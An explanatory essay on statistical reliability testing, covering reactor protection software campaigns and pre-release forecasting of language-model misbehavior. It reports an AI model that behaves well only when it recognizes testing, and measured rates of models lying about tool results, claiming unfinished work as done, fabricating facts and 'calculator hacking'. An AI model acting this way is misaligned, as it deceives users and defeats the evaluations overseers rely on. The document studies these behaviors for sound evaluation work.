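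Different prompts can also give dependent results. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, considers a model that recognizes when someone is testing it and adopts a single policy for the whole test. Because all its responses reflect that one choice, the total evidence is limited however many prompts the testers write. This is a practical version of Salako and Zhao's worst case, since such a model could behave well on every test prompt and differently in service.

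### When the oracle misses failures

The coverage of an oracle, c, is the probability that it rejects a response, given that the response is a failure on a demand drawn from the operational profile. A demand produces a visible failure only if the program fails and the oracle notices, which has probability c × pfd. The chance that the oracle reports no failure in n independent demands is therefore

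(1 − c × pfd)ⁿ.

Setting this equal to α gives the usual confidence bound, but on c × pfd, so the tester has to divide it by c to get a bound on the pfd. If c is 0.9, a run of 4,603 apparent successes shows with 99% confidence that 0.9 × pfd is at most 10⁻³, so the pfd is at most 1.11 × 10⁻³. To support the original claim of 10⁻³, the testers need ln 0.01 / ln(1 − 0.0009), or 5,115 demands. With a coverage of 0.5, they need about 9,200.

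An oracle that misses one failure in ten thus lengthens the test by only about a tenth, provided that it is equally likely to miss every kind of failure. Real oracles tend to detect some kinds well and miss others. Suppose that a program fails to trip on one demand in 10,000 and trips too late on one in 500, while the oracle checks only that a trip occurred. The pfd is 0.0021, but the oracle detects failures on only 0.0001 of demands, so the program has a 63% chance of passing the test of 4,603 demands. The coverage c is about 5%, yet the tester could have tried the oracle on a hundred missing trips, seen it catch them all and concluded that c was nearly 1.

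Strigini and Littlewood's Bayesian formulas let the oracle's coverage vary with the pfd, but the assessor must still know how it varies. An assessor who knows which failures the oracle misses can usually fix the oracle instead.

### Checking a protection system's response

A protection system's oracle mainly has to check that the system tripped in time. Engineers take the deadline from the plant's safety analysis, so the answer doesn't depend on the tester's opinion. A plant simulator can also check the result directly, such as whether the temperature stayed within its limit after the trip. Strigini and Littlewood see this as an advantage, because it tests the software against what the plant needs instead of against a design document that may be wrong. However, any mistake in the simulator will carry over to the oracle.

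Another option is to write a second version of the program and compare the outputs. The second version can be slow and simple, since it only has to run during testing. But if both versions are written from the same faulty specification, they will give the same wrong answer, and the comparison will not detect the failure.

Strigini and Littlewood attribute low coverage mainly to checks that a wrong answer can pass, outputs or timings that the oracle does not observe, and faults in the oracle itself. Testers can observe more by recording the program's internal values, but the recording code may change the program's behavior. For example, it can slow one task enough to prevent a timing failure that would occur in the plant. They therefore recommend leaving the recording code in the finished product, or running versions with and without it side by side and investigating any difference.

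An oracle with very tight tolerances will also raise false alarms by rejecting some correct responses, and someone has to examine each one before the test can continue. Strigini and Littlewood accept a small number of false alarms in exchange for higher coverage.

### When correctness is a matter of judgment

Strigini and Littlewood noted in 1997 that programs that solve vaguely defined problems or imitate human experts often lack a usable specification. Language models do both. Broadwater used another model, OpenAI's GPT-4o mini, to label each response. The labeling instructions required an explicit refusal of any harmful request, so a response that gave no dangerous help but never refused counted as a failure.

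| What counts as a failure | Gemma 3N E4B | GPT-OSS-20B |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful content | 5.4% | 1.3% |
| Harmful content or no explicit refusal | 19.5% | 1.7% |
| Harmful content, no explicit refusal or gibberish | 19.5% | 7.8% |

Depending on how failure is defined, Gemma fails 4, 11 or 2.5 times as often as GPT-OSS-20B. A reactor's designers can specify how late a trip may be, but there is no comparable specification for whether an evasive answer is a failure. Kaur therefore treats a failure rate as a property of the model, the prompts and the scoring rule together. A stricter rule gives a higher rate for the same responses.

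Even when people agree on a definition, the judge may apply it wrongly. Broadwater reviewed 100 randomly chosen outputs by hand. At GPT-OSS-20B's failure rate, such a sample would contain only about eight failures. A judge that missed one failure in ten would still have a 43% chance of catching all eight.

Feng, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Noisy but Valid*, correct for an imperfect judge statistically. They write the rate at which the judge reports failures as

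F + (c − F) × true failure rate,

where F is the chance that the judge rejects a correct response. People label a small sample, from which the testers estimate c and F, and the judge labels a much larger one. The test then allows for the error in both estimates. In one illustration, 100 human labels and 10,000 judged responses serve to check whether a model's failure rate is below 25%.

The method is poorly suited to a requirement such as 10⁻³. If F is 1% and c is 0.9, the judge rejects 1.00% of the responses of a perfect model and 1.09% of those of a model that only just meets the requirement. Testers would have to label nearly 50,000 correct responses to measure F precisely enough to tell these rates apart. They could instead review by hand every response that the judge rejects, including about 46 false alarms in 4,603 demands, but they would still need to know c because the judge misses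 some failures. To show with 95% confidence that c is at least 0.9, the judge must catch 29 known failures out of 29. A model with a pfd of 10⁻³ would take about 29,000 demands to produce that many failures, and people would have to check every response. Failures from a weaker model are easier to collect but may also be easier for the judge to detect.

Judges can also be better at some subjects than others. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) estimates the judge's error rates separately for groups of responses. When the groups differed, this gave more accurate estimates of the failure rate than using one pair of error rates for all responses, but each group needs its own human labels.

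Asking the same judge again is easy but adds little information, because a judge that misreads a response once will usually misread it again. *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* (2025) had language models rate each item ten times and found that, across 21 combinations of model and instructions on one benchmark, the ten ratings were equivalent to between 1.07 and 1.81 independent ones.

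## Test campaigns on reactor protection software

Reactor protection systems come closer than most software to meeting the conditions for a failure-free test. Operators normally reset them after every trip, and Bishop and Povyakalo point out that testers can run demands in quick succession, provided the response doesn't depend on the time since the reset. The table compares four campaigns on nuclear plants, using the same method to calculate the classical 99% bound on the probability of failure on demand (pfd) for each.

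| System | Claimed pfd | Failure-free demands | 99% bound on the pfd |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sizewell B primary protection system, Britain | 10⁻³ | 5,000 | 9.2 × 10⁻⁴ |
| Dungeness B data processing and control system, Britain | 10⁻² | 395 | 1.2 × 10⁻² |
| Advanced Test Reactor loop operating control system, US | 10⁻⁴ | 10,000 | 4.6 × 10⁻⁴ |
| Hinkley Point C protection system, Britain | 10⁻⁴ (inferred from the number of tests) | 50,000 planned | 9.2 × 10⁻⁵ |

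### The place of testing in British regulation

A company that wants to run a reactor in Britain writes a safety case, which sets out the argument and evidence that the plant is safe. The Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) then judges it. For computer-based safety systems, according to Bishop and Povyakalo, ONR requires two kinds of evidence. The first, production excellence, is evidence that the supplier developed the system well and followed the nuclear standards for hardware and software. The second, independent confidence-building measures, consists of further checks on the finished product, including statistical testing.

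Inspectors asked for much the same at Sizewell B. The parliamentary record *Sizewell B* (Hansard) lists excellence of production, independent assessment of the design, and comprehensive testing from prototype to production.

Each kind of check can find faults that another would miss. An analyst who compared the invented protection program with its specification would notice that the pressure limit was typed as 145 instead of 150, even if the error rarely caused a failure. The comparison would not reveal inaccurate sensor electronics. A random test exercises the real equipment but can easily miss a rare fault. ONR commissioned a review of 52 documents on software reliability, followed by two workshops in 2022. The reviewers concluded that no single method is enough to estimate software reliability accurately.

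EDF Energy, which runs Britain's nuclear power stations, applies the same scheme to devices it buys ready-made, such as relays and trip alarms. *Black Box Testing for Functional Safety* (Kuball, 2024) describes the steps. An assessor compares the manufacturer's development process with IEC 61508, and extra work compensates for any gaps. Independently of this, the operator chooses further checks, such as code analysis, records of earlier use or black-box tests, which look only at inputs and outputs. EDF uses specialist black-box testing mainly when a device needs high reliability or the manufacturer's evidence has significant gaps.

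ONR's guide for its inspectors, *Computer Based Safety Systems*, recommends statistical testing. The University of Bristol's *Statistical testing validates new protection software for nuclear power stations* quotes a senior ONR inspector who calls research by John May's group at Bristol a major factor in ONR's decision to recommend it. The university wrote this account for a national assessment of research, so it had reason to emphasize its own influence.

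### Sizewell B

In 1989 a member of Parliament asked whether it was wise for new reactors at Sizewell B and Hinkley Point C to rely solely on computers for their safety. The minister replied, according to Hansard (1989), that the reactors would have a computer-based primary protection system and a secondary system without computers. At Sizewell B, testers ran 5,000 simulated demands on the final version of the computer-based system to support the claim that it met its required probability of failure on demand (pfd) of 10⁻³, at 99% confidence.

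*Dynamic testing of the primary protection system* (Tooley and Stokes, 1992) describes the arrangements for the test campaign. Rolls-Royce and Associates developed the test harness, the equipment that feeds simulated signals to a system and records its response. The plan was to connect it to a representative set of the protection equipment in the second half of 1992. The campaign prompted Littlewood and Wright's retest rules.

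Accounts differ on whether the operator chose to run this test or had to. Bishop and Povyakalo describe it as part of a confidence-building program that the regulator required. Tooley and Stokes present it as part of the equipment's safety demonstration, which the operator was responsible for producing. Both could be accurate. According to Hansard (1990), the nuclear inspectorate, ONR's predecessor, would not allow fuel into the reactor until it had approved the operator's safety case, so the operator could have volunteered the test and still had little choice about it.

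Besides supporting the license, the result had a use in the plant's probabilistic risk assessment, which combines the frequencies of all the ways an accident could happen. Reviewers commissioned by ONR point out that most other figures in such an assessment are best estimates, so a software figure stated at high confidence can distort it. They discuss testing to 50% confidence for this purpose. After 5,000 successes, the 50% bound is 1.4 × 10⁻⁴, compared with 9.2 × 10⁻⁴ at 99%. The lower figure is fairer for comparing software with pumps and valves, but it is a poor basis for a license, because up to half of all bounds calculated this way could be too low.

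### Dungeness B and smaller devices

Dungeness B, an older station on the south coast of England, needed to replace its obsolescent data processing system, which the University of Bristol describes as the operators' alarm system. *Application of Statistical Testing to the Data Processing and Control System* (Gough and Kuball, 2014) reports 395 tests without a failure. The aim was to show that the parts with the higher safety requirements had a probability of failure on demand below 10⁻². A system exactly at that limit would pass all 395 tests 1.9% of the time, which agrees with the paper's claim of at least 98% confidence. Reaching 99% would have taken 64 more failure-free tests. Gough and Kuball also had to develop many supporting tools and procedures.

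Kuball has since described smaller campaigns at EDF. One tested relays that protect the motors of gas circulators, which drive coolant gas through a reactor. The testers wrote four operating sequences, such as start-up and normal operation, and split the demands in each equally among four protection functions. The equal split looks like a convention rather than a measurement. If one function actually accounted for half of the demands, the bound on the pfd would double, as the section on mismatched profiles explained. Together with other black-box tests, the campaign supported a pfd below 10⁻² with high confidence. It cost about £50,000 to £70,000 and took two years, including delays from the pandemic. Specifying the tests took three to six months, and running and analyzing them took about six more.

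Another campaign tested a replacement for the controller that vents steam-generator pressure. The engineers simulated the plant, randomly varied the steam volume, starting pressure and speed of the pressure changes, and compared the new controller with a model and the old controller. The tests exposed a configuration error that arose because EDF lacked information about the new controller's internal algorithm. After the engineers corrected the error, the controller passed every test.

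The third campaign tested two devices that work in sequence. A detector watches strain gauges for a change of more than 60 units in seven seconds, a sign that a structural spine has broken, and a second device then sounds the alarm. The testers put more than 3,000 randomized strain signals through the detector, each about a minute long, and inserted a fault such as a broken wire or a power loss into about a tenth of them. The detector missed some changes that were just fast enough to require an alarm. It had rounded the seven-second interval down to five, which its documentation did not mention. A steady rise of 10 units a second, for example, reaches 70 units in seven seconds but only 50 in five, so the detector would have missed it if its threshold was still 60 units.

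The engineers changed the detector's settings and ran a fresh set of tests, which it passed. Littlewood and Wright criticized starting again from zero, but it does little harm here because the new run was more than six times as long as the 459 tests needed for a pfd of 10⁻² at 99% confidence. The operational profile is a bigger weakness, because experts designed the strain signals and the bound applies only to the mix they chose.

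### The Advanced Test Reactor

The most fully documented campaign took place at Idaho National Laboratory, whose Advanced Test Reactor irradiates samples of fuel and other materials, some of them in tubes with their own loops of pressurized water. Chu and colleagues tested the computer that controls one of these loops. The computer also trips the reactor if the loop's flow or pressure falls too low or its temperature rises too high, since boiling in the loop can increase the reactor's power.

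The computer's reliability goal was a probability of failure on demand (pfd) of 10⁻⁴. Starting from a uniform prior, the researchers calculated that 10,000 failure-free demands would bring the posterior mean down to that figure. This is a weaker standard than the British one. After 10,000 successes, the posterior probability that the pfd is at or below 10⁻⁴ is only 63%, and raising it to 99% would take about 46,000 failure-free demands.

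The researchers took their profile from the reactor's probabilistic risk assessment, which lists the combinations of equipment failures that would create a demand and how often each is expected to occur. They drew 10,000 samples from the 200 most frequent combinations, which make up about 99% of the expected demands. At the assessment's predicted rate of roughly one demand a year, the test represents about 10,000 years of operation. A risk assessment may record only that a valve closes, so the researchers added 13 models of how failures unfold. In one, a valve takes between 15 and 45 seconds to close, with every time in that range equally likely. A standard simulation program then calculated the pressures, temperatures and flows, running for a few days on four personal computers.

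Three of the 200 combinations make up 86% of the expected demands, and all three stop the cooling of the loop's heat exchanger. The simulation did not include the equipment on the far side of the exchanger, so the researchers represented all such failures as a steady decline in heat transfer over a random time of up to 1,670 seconds. They also assumed that the reactor was always at full power, so most of the 10,000 demands differed only in how long the decline took. The rarest combination had about a 14% chance of appearing in the test.

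The tests also left out some of the most severe accidents, in which a pipe break would boil the water in the loop in less than 0.3 seconds, the longest the computer takes to respond. They therefore do not support the risk assessment's assumption that the computer could handle small breaks of this kind.

The researchers built the test rig around a development copy of the control computer, which had the same software as the one at the reactor. A personal computer converted the simulated readings into the electrical currents that real sensors produce, updated them every 0.1 seconds and recorded any trip. It supplied 14 sensor signals. The researchers held the more than 200 other inputs at fixed values because they assumed these inputs do not affect the trip.

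The researchers had no engineering analysis of how late a trip could safely be. Their oracle counted a trip as on time if it came after two of the three sensors for a reading had crossed the limit and no more than half a second after three consecutive readings had done so. The half second was stricter than the system's design requirement, which allowed at least 0.78 seconds.

In the first run, 964 trips came too early and, by a similar rule, 27 came too late. The researchers had assumed that the computer read its inputs every 0.3 seconds, but the interval varied between 0.1 and 0.3 seconds. They had also added artificial noise to the readings. They removed the noise, calibrated the equipment more carefully and reran the same 10,000 scenarios. This time 61 trips fell outside the window.

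| Reading that caused the trip | Tests | Too early | Too late |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inlet temperature | 9,174 | 0 | 0 |
| Flow | 413 | 0 | 0 |
| Pressure | 336 | 16 | 0 |
| Outlet temperature | 77 | 0 | 45 |

More than half of the trips caused by outlet temperature looked late. The researchers traced all 61 anomalies to small inaccuracies, within the manufacturer's tolerance, in the modules that convert the signals. After they corrected the readings, no trips were late and only four were slightly early. They concluded that the software had not failed in 10,000 tests. They also calculated that if the late trips did count as failures, the mean probability of failure would be 4.6 × 10⁻³, 46 times the figure for the software. Even if no late trip counts as a failure, 77 successes show with 99% confidence only that the system misses fewer than about 6% of the demands that depend on outlet temperature.

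A more serious anomaly occurred in the first run, when the computer never ordered a trip during a simulated pump failure, although the readings stayed past the limit for a long time. The researchers repeated the scenario 100 times, and the computer tripped every time. They excluded the failure from the results and attributed it to the test setup, which had handled that group of tests slightly differently. They may be right, but 100 successes are weak evidence. The test computer and the control computer were not synchronized, so identical inputs could arrive at different points in the control computer's cycle. A timing fault that caused a failure in 1% of repetitions would have had a 37% chance of not appearing in any of the 100. Counting the failure would double the mean estimate of the failure probability for that run to 2 × 10⁻⁴.

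The risk assessment showed that this mattered little for the reactor, because a separate plant protection system backs up the loop's computer. Chu and colleagues therefore suggest that fewer tests would have been enough.

### From the UK EPR to Hinkley Point C

EDF is building the UK EPR reactor design at Hinkley Point C in the west of England. Early in the regulator's review, the designers, EDF and the French company AREVA, had to strengthen their case for the reactor's computers. According to the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), they offered to claim lower reliability for the computer-based systems and to add a backup that did not use computers.

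For the protection system itself, the companies proposed 5,000 statistical tests on the real equipment and possibly 50,000 on a simulator, as research. ONR's *Protection System Independent Confidence Building Measures* records that the regulator still expected 50,000, which would support a pfd of 10⁻⁴ at 99% confidence. The tests had to use the final version of the software and start after the factory acceptance tests. ONR also asked the companies to calculate how many tests were reasonably practicable, given the schedule. Running 50,000 tests continuously on one set of equipment would take about five weeks at one minute per test, or almost a year at ten minutes per test.

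A simulator can run many tests at once, but it may not run the program that the plant will use. EDF and AREVA's *I&C tools, development process and substantiation* (2012) describes how engineers draw the protection functions as diagrams, from which tools generate code once for a simulation environment and again for the plant's own processors. Tests in the simulation environment would exercise the logic of the diagrams, but not the plant's processors, timing or input modules. At the Advanced Test Reactor, nearly all the anomalies came from the signal hardware and the timing.

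Statistical testing was one of three measures for building confidence in the system. The companies also planned to analyze the code mathematically and to check the compiler, the program that translates source code into machine code. One option for checking it was to compare the machine code with the source code, as engineers had done at Sizewell B.

According to the University of Bristol, by 2017 EDF had proposed to run the 50,000 tests on the final software release, and Hitachi and Westinghouse had included statistical testing in their plans for other British reactors. ONR's *Inspection of factory acceptance testing of the protection system* (2021) examined the arrangements for the factory tests. In March 2024, according to ONR (2024), engineers were running functional tests at Erlangen in Germany on version 2 of the software, effectively the version to be delivered to the site. The inspector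 approved the arrangements and planned to review the test records later. Functional tests check the system against its requirements and come before the statistical tests. ONR's 2024 report gives no results from the 50,000 tests.

### Building a claim from tests of the parts

At both Sizewell B and Hinkley Point C, testers could get hardware to statistically test only one component of the system. Bishop and Povyakalo show how to calculate a bound for the whole system from separate failure-free tests of its components.

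Bishop and Povyakalo start by finding the combinations of component failures that would defeat the system. If three units each decide whether to trip the reactor and two must agree, any two failures are enough. They then assume the worst case, in which the components in a combination always fail together. Engineers who analyze hardware would usually multiply the units' failure probabilities instead, perhaps with an allowance for shared causes, but Bishop and Povyakalo avoid this because separately written programs often fail on the same inputs.

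The tests limit how likely such a joint failure can be. If component i passes nᵢ tests and has a pfd of qᵢ, the results are consistent with confidence level 1 − α only if, approximately,

n₁q₁ + n₂q₂ + … ≤ ln(1/α).

This is the same budget that limited the failure probabilities of demand classes in an earlier section. If two units fail together with probability p, this uses up p × (n₁ + n₂) of the budget and adds p to the system's pfd. The worst case therefore spends the whole budget on the combination with the fewest tests in total. If that total is N_min, then

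pfd of the system ≤ ln(1/α) / N_min.

| Arrangement | Tests of each component | Fewest tests in any combination that defeats the system | 95% bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three identical units, two must agree | 100, 100 and 2,800 | 3,000 | 0.0010 |
| Three different units, two must agree | 1,000 each | 2,000 | 0.0015 |
| Three different units, two must agree | 100, 100 and 2,800 | 200 | 0.0150 |
| Two devices that must both work | 3,000 each | 3,000 | 0.0010 |

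Identical units with the same inputs fail on the same demands, so tests on one set of equipment can support a claim for a whole protection system, provided that every set runs the same software. If the units in a three-unit system differ, 3,000 tests of one unit provide no evidence about a fault that only the other two share.

The method therefore gives a worse bound for different units than for identical ones, although engineers normally use different designs to make a system more reliable. The bound describes the worst case that the tests allow. Different programs may well fail together less often than identical ones, but to use this in the calculation the assessor would need to know what share of their failures coincide. Bishop and Povyakalo think this figure would be hard to justify without more research.

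Components that matter more should get more tests. Suppose a system needs component A and at least one of components B and C. With 3,000 tests in total, running 1,000 on each component gives a 95% bound of 0.003, while running 1,500 on A and 750 each on B and C gives 0.002.

The last row of the table matches the case of EDF's strain detector and alarm, which the engineers could not test together in large numbers. Kuball reports that they set a stricter pfd target for each device than for the pair, which would make sense if they planned to add the two figures. Under Bishop and Povyakalo's method, 3,000 successes on each device give the pair a bound of 0.001, the same as for one device alone, because in the worst case all the failure probability is in one device.

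The bound covers only the software in the tested components, so engineers have to calculate hardware failures separately. The test demands must also match what each component would receive in the complete system. EDF's testers fed the alarm device simulated signals, so the tests would not have covered any signal from the real detector that nobody had thought to simulate.

### Costs, faults found and the accuracy of the estimate

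The published campaigns show that running thousands of realistic demands is affordable, at least for small systems. The relay campaign cost about as much as employing one engineer for a year. Random tests also found important errors in the valve controller and the strain detector before the devices went into service, and neither discovery depended on an accurate profile. The University of Bristol reports that in a trial on a turret control program that had already passed industry-standard tests, statistical testing found all the faults those tests had found and some they had missed.

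The campaigns provide much less evidence that the estimated pfd was right. A clean run of 5,000 demands gives the same bound whether the profile is accurate or badly wrong. A rig or an oracle can also easily produce misleading results, as the anomalies in Idaho show. Those errors made a working system look faulty, so the researchers investigated. An error that made a faulty system look correct would not have prompted them to do so. Published reports also likely favor successful campaigns, since a supplier whose system failed has less reason to write about it.

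Service records could in principle be used to check the estimates, but protection devices rarely have to act. Kuball notes that the relays have operated for more than two years without problems. If each relay received one demand a year, a relay with a pfd of 0.01 would have a 98% chance of handling two years of demands correctly, and one with a pfd of 0.1, ten times the limit, would still have an 81% chance.

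## Test estimates compared with failures in use

To check a failure rate estimated from operational testing, somebody has to count the software's failures in service and compare the two rates. Engineers have rarely published such comparisons. The older evidence from industry mostly shows that programs improved after developers adopted operational testing, which does not establish that the estimates were right.

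### Field evidence from the 1980s and 1990s

Strigini and Littlewood summarize Musa's results from International DEFINITY, an AT&T telephone system. Compared with the previous major release, customers reported a tenth as many problems, maintenance cost a tenth as much, system testing took half as long, and product introduction took 30% less time. The project adopted other quality techniques at the same time, so the share of the improvement due to operational testing is unknown. Musa also found that 20% of the operations made up 90% of use and that 20% of the faults caused 95% of the failures, which helps explain why testing the busiest operations first improved the system quickly. These results compare one release with another, so they do not show how well test estimates predicted failures in use.

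A NASA experiment from the same period has a similar limitation. The Software Engineering Laboratory at Goddard Space Flight Center tried three testing methods on two projects each. The two methods that used operational testing for acceptance took about half the testing effort of the third. The researchers judged quality by defect density at the acceptance test, not by failures in service.

Michael Lyu worked on reliability predictions for five space projects at the Jet Propulsion Laboratory and a million-line telecommunications program at Bellcore. He concluded that accurate predictions are possible in most circumstances if the tests reproduce the operating environment as closely as possible. Researchers usually judged such predictions by comparing each one with the next failures in the same record. One example uses Musa's failure times from the testing of a command and control system. After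 every tenth failure, a reliability growth model estimated the mean time to the next one, and the later failure times show how accurate the estimates were.

| Failures so far | Estimated mean time to the next failure | Average of the next ten times between failures |
|---|---|---|
| 40 | 289 seconds | 371 seconds |
| 60 | 393 seconds | 363 seconds |
| 80 | 490 seconds | 879 seconds |
| 100 | 776 seconds | 740 seconds |
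| 120 | 896 seconds | 1,788 seconds |

An average of ten such times typically varies by about a third through chance alone, so three of the five estimates fit well. The other two were about half the later average. Programmers were still repairing faults, which lengthened the later times. All of these failures occurred during testing, so the comparison checks the model but not whether the operational profile matched how customers would use the system.

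Littlewood and Strigini cite a 1986 paper by Currit, Dyer and Mills as a case where later use validated predictions from tests. According to Strigini and Littlewood, there was still too little experience by 1997 for a tester to know beforehand which approximations in an operational profile are harmless.

Adams's 1984 data came from nine large IBM products. A fault that causes a failure about once in 5,000 years of running often shows up only in the combined experience of many customers. If 1,000 customers ran the program continuously, the fault would cause a failure about once in five years. Removing 100 such faults lowers a customer's failure rate by 0.02 failures a year. Removing a single fault that causes a failure every five years lowers it by 0.2 failures a year, according to *Reliability is a user-specific property of large language models*.

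Some faults found in use would also probably have been caught by realistic testing. A synchronization fault delayed the first launch of the Space Shuttle, and Strigini and Littlewood estimated its probability at more than one in 100 per mission. Even at one in 100, a test of 300 realistic simulated launches would have had a 95% chance of revealing it.

### Too few demands to check a protection system

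As the example of EDF's relays showed, a failure-free service record is weak evidence that a test estimate was right, even over a plant's whole lifetime. With a demand every two years for 40 years, a system with a probability of failure on demand (pfd) of 10⁻³ has a 98% chance of handling all 20 demands, and a system with a pfd of 10⁻² has an 82% chance.

A failure would be much more informative than 20 successes, since a system with a pfd of 10⁻³ has only a 2% chance of failing in 20 demands. But the engineers would then have to find out whether the profile, the simulator or the oracle had been wrong, or whether they had been unlucky.

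It takes about 300 demands without a failure to show from service data alone, with 95% confidence, that the pfd is no worse than 10⁻². At one demand every two years, that is 600 years of operation. Fifteen plants could provide it in 40 years, but only if they all kept the same software and met similar demands. Checking the statistical method would take even more data. A 99% bound should be too low for at most one system in 100, and a researcher would need to know the true pfds of hundreds of tested systems to see whether that holds.

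Strigini and Littlewood advise operators to record the demands that occur in service and compare them with those in the test, since a large difference would be a warning about the test profile. They add that there is no definitive measure of a profile's accuracy, even once the real profile is known.

### Replaying real conversations before a release

Companies that run language models have far more data, because their users make very many demands and the models fail often enough for researchers to count the failures within weeks. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) used such data to forecast how often OpenAI's models would misbehave in ChatGPT, then measured how often they did after release.

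The researchers started with users' conversations with the previous model. They cut each one off after a randomly chosen user message and had the new model write the next reply. Another model, GPT-5 Thinking, graded each reply for 20 kinds of misbehavior, such as hateful content or lying about the result of a tool. The researchers used the share of replies with each misbehavior as the forecast of its rate. After the release, they applied the same graders to real conversations with the new model.

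This is operational testing with recorded demands. Each demand is a conversation up to a user's message. The recordings do not cover all use of ChatGPT, because the researchers used only conversations from users who let OpenAI use their data, and left out business customers, temporary chats, programs that call the models directly and conversations with attached files. They analyzed about 1.3 million conversations with four models of the GPT-5 series, from August 2025 to March 2026.

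The forecasts for GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 were retrospective. For GPT-5.4, the researchers registered forecasts on March 6, 2026, before the release. They then improved the simulation and registered new forecasts on April 20, when the model was already in use but a day before anyone on the team looked at the outcomes.

Because the same graders labeled the simulated and the real replies, a match between forecast and outcome doesn't show that either rate is correct. If the graders miss half of all lies about tools in both sets, the forecast can still match the outcome exactly.

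### How good the forecasts were

The correlation between forecast and real rates was 0.91 on a logarithmic scale, across 60 forecasts covering 20 kinds of misbehavior in three releases. On this scale, a forecast of double the real rate is an equally large error whether the real rate is 2 or 200 per 100,000 replies.

A high correlation is easy to get here, because some kinds of misbehavior are much more common than others in every model. For GPT-5.4, the real rates ranged from about 2 to 322 per 100,000 replies. Based on the published rates for that release, the simulation's predictions had a correlation of 0.88 with the real rates, and reusing the rates of the previous model, GPT-5.2, gave 0.87. The typical error was also about the same for both methods, a factor of roughly 1.5.

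Williams and colleagues had registered two baselines, one of which was to reuse the old rates. The table gives some of their results for GPT-5.4, in cases per 100,000 replies.

| Misbehavior | Forecast from simulation | Rate of the previous model | Real rate after release |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about tools | 198 | 65 | 207 |
| Hateful content | 25 | 18 | 39 |
| Claiming to have completed unfinished work | 281 | 256 | 259 |
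| Harassment | 37 | 56 | 63 |
| Fabricated facts | 127 | 268 | 322 |
| Calculator hacking | 1.7 | 11 | 35 |

The simulation correctly predicted that lying about tools would become about three times as common, an increase no one could have predicted from the old rate. Its largest error was for calculator hacking, in which a model uses its web browser to do arithmetic while behaving as though it were searching. The real rate was 21 times the forecast.

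Williams and colleagues compared the methods with a score that gives a forecast a larger penalty the lower the probability it assigned to the observed number of cases. The simulation beat the old rates on 11 of the 20 kinds of misbehavior, but its average score was slightly worse. If the two methods were equally good, a result at least this favorable to the simulation would occur by chance about two times in three. The data did not support the researchers' prediction that the simulation would do better.

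The simulation did better where rates changed a lot. It was closer to the new rate than the old rate was for eight of the 11 kinds of misbehavior whose real rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5, and for three of the other nine. A developer can't use this result to choose between the methods before a release, because nobody yet knows which rates will change a lot. The comparison also favors the simulation, since the old rate is by definition wrong by a factor of at least 1.5 for every misbehavior in the first group.

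The other baseline came from OpenAI's existing safety tests, which consist of real prompts that had made earlier models misbehave. To turn the test scores into rates, the researchers fitted a line for each kind of misbehavior to the scores and real rates of three earlier models. The simulation's estimates were closer to the real rates than this baseline's for six of the nine kinds of misbehavior the tests cover, and further off for harassment, self-harm and violence. The researchers corrected an error in this baseline after seeing the outcomes, so they don't treat the result as confirming their hypothesis.

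The safety tests were worse than the simulation at predicting whether a rate would rise or fall. Over three releases, 13 rates of disallowed content changed by a factor of at least 1.5. The simulation predicted the direction correctly for 12 of them and the tests for seven, about as many as guessing would. Of all 27 changes, including the smaller ones, the simulation got 20 right and the tests 16. The tests concentrate on prompts that earlier models failed on, much as a debug tester concentrates on awkward values, so their failure rates do not reflect ordinary use.

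### The replay environment and drift in the conversations

The forecasts could be wrong because the simulation ran the model under different conditions from the real service, or because people's conversations had changed since the sample was taken. To separate these causes, Williams and colleagues had GPT-5.4 replay conversations from its own real use, so any difference between its replayed and real rates came from the replay environment. To measure the effect of changed conversations, they compared how GPT-5.4 replied to conversations from its own users with how it replied to those from GPT-5.2's users, using the same replay environment for both.

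The replay environment caused most of the largest errors. With a perfect one, the worst error for GPT-5.4 would have been a factor of about 2.5 instead of 21. The researchers suspect that the main cause was a difference between the software that generated the simulated replies and the software that serves real users, and they say they have since fixed it. The replay error and the remaining error can partly cancel, so an accurate forecast doesn't prove that the simulation was realistic.

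The mix of conversations also matters. The rate of a typical misbehavior varied more from week to week while one model was in service than from one model to the next. OpenAI also changed the models' standing instructions during these periods, so the variation may not come only from users. Williams and colleagues sampled conversations from the whole period before each release, but now think the most recent ones would have been better.

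A poor operational profile makes forecasts less accurate, as in tests with WildChat, a public collection of conversations that volunteers held with GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 in 2023 and 2024. When Williams and colleagues replayed 100,000 of these conversations, the forecasts were off by a factor of 2.4 on average, compared with 1.75 for recent ChatGPT conversations. Sheahan and Carroll (2026), in *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, tested five OpenAI models with the same conversations. About 95% of the forecasts were within a factor of 11 of the real rate. Errors were about 37 times larger for six kinds of misbehavior that mostly arise when a model uses tools or carries out long tasks. The WildChat sample contained few demands of the kind that cause these failures, since about two-thirds of its conversations had at most two user messages and 3% consisted only of a greeting.

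### Failures too rare to replay

OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) says its method can't be expected to measure misbehavior rarer than about one in 200,000 messages. If a catastrophic failure occurs once in 10 million conversations, a simulation of a million conversations has about a 10% chance of containing one.

Williams and colleagues also looked for new kinds of misbehavior in about 700,000 real conversations with GPT-5.4 and found none. They concluded that no new kind occurred in more than about 3 of every 100,000 conversations. At that rate, a misbehavior would appear about 20 times on average in a sample of this size, and the chance of fewer than ten cases would be about 0.5%. The argument has the same structure as a failure-free test and makes a similar assumption about the oracle, that the search finds any misbehavior that occurs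 at least ten times. The only evidence for this is that the same kind of search, applied retrospectively to a simulation of GPT-5.1, would have found calculator hacking before release. Calculator hacking was fairly common in that model, so this doesn't show that the search would find rarer or better hidden misbehavior.

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports a later simulation, of a more powerful model, on more than 54,000 tasks that employees had given to Codex, its programming agent. Astra received about half as many flags for serious misaligned behavior as its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Even if 54,000 independent tasks had produced no flags, the 99% upper confidence bound on the flag rate would be about one in 12,000, and it would apply to employees' tasks, not customers'. A correction six days after publication added that an absence of observed failures does not establish reliability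 across settings.

### Reliability for a particular user

The ChatGPT forecasts give one rate for everyone in the sample. Strigini and Littlewood warned in 1997, about word processors and spreadsheets, that testers can build a profile for an average user who does not exist. Xingyu Zhao extends this warning to language models in *Reliability is a user-specific property of large language models* (November 2026), arguing that an assessor should state a reliability claim for particular users, conditions of use and a fixed version of the service.

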